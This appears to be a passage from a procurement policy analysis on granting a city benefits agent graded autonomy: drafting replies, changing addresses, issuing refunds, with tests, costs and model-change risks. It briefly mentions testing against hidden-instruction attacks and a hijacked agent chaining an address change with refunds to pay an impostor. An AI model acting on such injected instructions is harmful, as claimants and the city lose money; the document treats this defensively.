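One of ExxonMobil's systems can find and repair gaps in drilling data without help, which would qualify it for A4. The company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells and stays at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the examples explain the company's reasoning but don't show that the levels prevented any harm.

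### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals differ on what makes a use risky. Suppose the agent drafts a letter refusing a benefit, and a busy caseworker signs it. Rabanser and colleagues would treat this as a lower-risk use because a person reviews the letter. TAIRC judges risk by what people do with the output, on the grounds that text harmless as a private suggestion can be dangerous as an official finding. TAIRC's approach suits a benefits office better, since the letter could deprive someone of a benefit. The US federal memos treat high-impact AI similarly.

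San José's approach and TAIRC's rule also differ on low-risk tools. San José's approach saves time, but an agent's permissions can grow. If a city approves a drafting tool without a file, and a later update lets the tool edit records, nobody can look up what the city originally allowed. TAIRC's rule would at least leave a short record.

Researchers also disagree about who should set the level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy, based on its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. Zheng and colleagues leave the decision to the organization that uses the agent. A certificate could help a city with no technical staff, but it would need renewing whenever one of those details changed. The certifier might also know little about the harm a missed payment can do.

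The same autonomy label can mean different things on different scales. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), A3 means that an agent acts alone within set limits, whereas ExxonMobil's A3 means that it acts under supervision. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, and they place an agent that asks for approval only when the stakes are high at level 4 of 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that some scales measure task performance, while others measure the role of the agent or the user. A contract should therefore list the permitted actions rather than rely on a level number.

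### Three levels for the benefits office

Each row below includes everything in the rows above it. The thresholds are suggestions, and the tests are the ones the office would use for acceptance.

| What the agent may do | Documents | Vendor's results | Tests | Contract rights | Moves up when | Moves down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies that staff check and send | The office's list of permitted uses; system card; dated list of the agent's parts; SOC 2 Type 2 report | Success rate by type of question and language | 100 past cases; planted errors to test staff | Logs; notice of changes; the right to suspend the agent or leave | It passes the tests for changing addresses | Staff miss too many planted errors, and the office stops using it for those questions |
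| Change addresses | List of every tool and what it can alter | pass^5; rule violations by severity | 475 past record changes; a copy of the record system; 500 attempts with hidden instructions; 3,000 live proposals; a shared outside security test | A test copy; logs of old and new entries; incident reports within 24 hours | It makes at most one serious error in six months of checks and passes the refund tests | It makes a second serious error, or a change is missing from the log |
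| Issue refunds of up to $500 | Insurance policy that covers wrong payments | Wrong payments by refund size, with and without tool faults | 475 past refunds; 3,000 live refunds of up to $50; new checks each time the cap rises | Consent before changes; nightly tests; help correcting affected cases | The office raises the cap in steps to $500 | Any serious error pauses refunds; a second error or a new model means it can only propose them |

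An address change would fit ExxonMobil's A3 because staff can restore the old entry from a log, though this helps only if someone notices the error before an important letter goes to the wrong address. Refunds without approval would normally be A4. An overnight hold that lets staff cancel suspicious refunds could lower them to A3, so a cheap safeguard can matter as much as a better model.

Permissions that look modest alone can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can change an address and then issue a refund could post a cheque to an impostor. The office should test such sequences and set its demands for the whole agent accordingly.

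Koch and Wellbrock offer four tests for deciding which limits software should enforce: whether the system can observe the event, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether there is time to intervene, and whether records could later prove what happened. A $500 limit passes all four, so the payment system should enforce it. A rule that allows extra help for "exceptional hardship" isn't clear enough to automate, so a caseworker should decide those claims at every level.

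### Moving between levels

Reducing the agent's authority should be quick. Zheng and colleagues' scheme lets a company move an agent from acting back to advising without reassessing what it can do. Increasing the agent's authority should be slower and require new tests.

A major change to a public contract can require a new competition. The solicitation should therefore describe all three levels, ask for a price for each, and state that the office might never use the higher ones. If the vendor earns more at a higher level, it has a reason to fix faults but also to keep quiet about incidents, so the office should use its own logs to decide whether to move the agent up a level.

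### What the evidence would cost

Running an agent on test cases is fairly cheap. Using data from the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one run of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks cost a median of $22, or $0.44 a task. The most expensive run cost $3.61 a task. Across nine benchmarks, the leaderboard project made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*).

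Long technical tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a coding benchmark that cost more than $2,200 to run once with one model. In *Video2World* (2026), which had agents build interactive simulations from videos, an attempt cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5 and $6 with GPT-6 Astra. Benefits cases are probably closer to the airline tasks, so the estimate below uses $4 an attempt. The office should still ask for a bill from a small trial, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that published costs differed from standardized estimates by up to 11.7 times.

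The other assumptions are:

- Staff time costs $50 an hour, including overheads.
- Two finalists take the past-case tests, and only the winner takes the rest.
- Two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on every past case, and marking a draft takes five minutes.
- Setting up the tests takes one person-week for drafts, four with address changes and six with refunds. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software.
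- Live trials add two minutes of checking per proposal and five per refund.
- Ten offices share the cost of two $60,000 outside tests.

| Cost | Drafts replies | Also changes addresses | Also issues refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys and marking | $2,500 | $10,400 | $18,300 |
| Setting up the tests | $2,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Extra checking in live trials | $0 | $5,000 | $17,500 |
| Agent's test runs | $800 | $7,000 | $10,800 |
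| Share of outside tests | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,300** | **$42,400** | **$70,600** |
| **Share of a $600,000 contract** | **1%** | **7%** | **12%** |

Staff time makes up about two-thirds of the cost for refunds. At $14 an attempt, the test runs would cost about $38,000 instead of $10,800. If the office alone paid for both outside tests, the total would be about $179,000, or 30% of the contract. The estimate leaves out legal work, insurance and the vendor's own costs, some of which it would pass on in its price. A contract for drafting alone would probably be worth less than $600,000, so the evidence would cost a larger share of it.

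The office can save money on testing more easily when choosing finalists than when setting pass marks. Ndzomga found that using only tasks of medium difficulty, which 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents well. The smaller sets were worse at predicting an agent's actual score. They also leave out easy tasks such as routine address changes, where a rare error could affect many claimants.

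### What a failure would cost

Suppose the agent issues 20,000 refunds a year, averaging $300 each, and the city can't recover wrong payments. The refunds total $6 million a year, and the evidence costs about $23,500 a year over three years. Testing would pay for itself if it reduced the share of wrong refunds by 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.6%. If the office paid for the outside tests by itself, the reduction would have to be about one percentage point.

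An attack could cost much more in a short time. With 250 working days a year, the office would issue about 80 refunds a day. If the payment system capped refunds at that number, a hijacked agent could pay out $40,000 a day. An attack that nobody noticed for a working week could cost $200,000, as much as the vendor's annual fee.

Drafts and address changes put less of the city's money at risk, but they can still hurt claimants. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of 10,000 address changes wrong, and one in five of the affected claimants misses a letter and loses $1,000 in benefits. The city pays nothing, but ten people lose a total of $10,000.

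Such losses can be large, as they were in Michigan. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency bought MiDAS, a system with automated fraud detection. Kim and Kesari report that over the next two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud and had a false-positive rate of 93%. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, or about $590 per person. At that rate, wrongly refusing 200 refunds would cost the benefits office nearly $118,000. This estimate is high because a fraud accusation is more serious than a refused refund. Michigan's contract had no meaningful requirement for bias tests or independent performance audits, which might have exposed the problem earlier.

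### Do heavy demands favour large vendors?

Large companies can spread the cost of documents and lawyers over many contracts. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that the first draft of the GSA clause could burden small businesses most, partly because it required documents within 30 days of award. Will reports that vendors predicted a "chilling effect" and said they might have to sell to the government outside GSA. Even after GSA softened the clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, told Will that parts of it could still hamper companies that want to sell to the public sector.

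These are predictions from companies with a stake in the outcome. Public AI contracts are already concentrated, even under light demands. Kim and Kesari cite a count of 621 state contracts in which the top ten vendors had over $715 million in potential value. They argue that clear standards would help small companies that have no government affairs staff, but they offer no data either. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, describes a deal that came days after the GSA clause became mandatory, but one contract is weak evidence of the clause's effect.

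Nobody appears to have compared how many small vendors bid with and without such demands. The office should pay for the tests itself, require vendors to submit only the documents in the table, and track how many small ones bid.

### Do they delay useful services?

The tests for refunds would take at least four months after award. If the agent would have saved ten minutes on each refund, the delay would cost the office up to $56,000 in staff time. Adding that to the cost of the evidence raises the break-even reduction in wrong refunds from 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Claimants would also have to wait longer before payments became faster.

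Kim and Kesari answer that sorting by risk lets low-risk systems through quickly, and that San José runs its reviews without a dedicated budget line. They don't report how long its high-risk reviews take. The three levels would reduce the delay, because the agent could start drafting after its 100-case test and continue during the other trials. An office that finished every test before using the agent would lose that time saving.

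### Does the evidence become paperwork?

Disclosure requirements often fall short in practice. Vendors left out performance results on more than half of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, and *New research*, a summary of that work, describes responsible procurement as "a relationship, not compliance". Kim and Kesari acknowledge that New York City has struggled to enforce its law requiring companies to disclose information about AI hiring tools. TAIRC observes that an agency can receive hundreds of pages from a vendor and still lack the evidence it needs.

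The office can limit paperwork by writing down, before it asks for a document, which decision the document could change. A list of the agent's tools could lead the office to remove a permission, but a statement of the vendor's AI principles probably wouldn't change anything. The office should also give the finished file to someone who didn't work on the purchase and ask why it chose this agent. If that person can't tell from the file, adding more pages won't help. No published trials seem to have tested whether a smaller evidence package leads to better purchases.

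### What happens when the model changes?

Evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without announcing it and kept the same name. TAIRC points out that a file can become misleading even if every statement in it is true, because the system card may accurately describe the old model.

On the same assumptions, retesting the refund agent with new cases would cost about $42,000. Two model changes in three years would bring the total cost of evidence to about $155,000, and testing would then have to cut wrong refunds by about 0.9 percentage points to pay for itself. If the vendor changed the model every six months, five retests would cost $210,000, and the agent would spend over half its time with reduced authority because the live trials take more than three months.

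The office can lower this cost by asking for a model version that stays fixed for at least a year and by skipping updates it doesn't need. There seem to be no public figures on how often an update makes a government's agent worse, so nobody can calculate how much retesting is worthwhile. An office that can't afford to retest refunds should limit the agent to drafting, which costs far less to retest.
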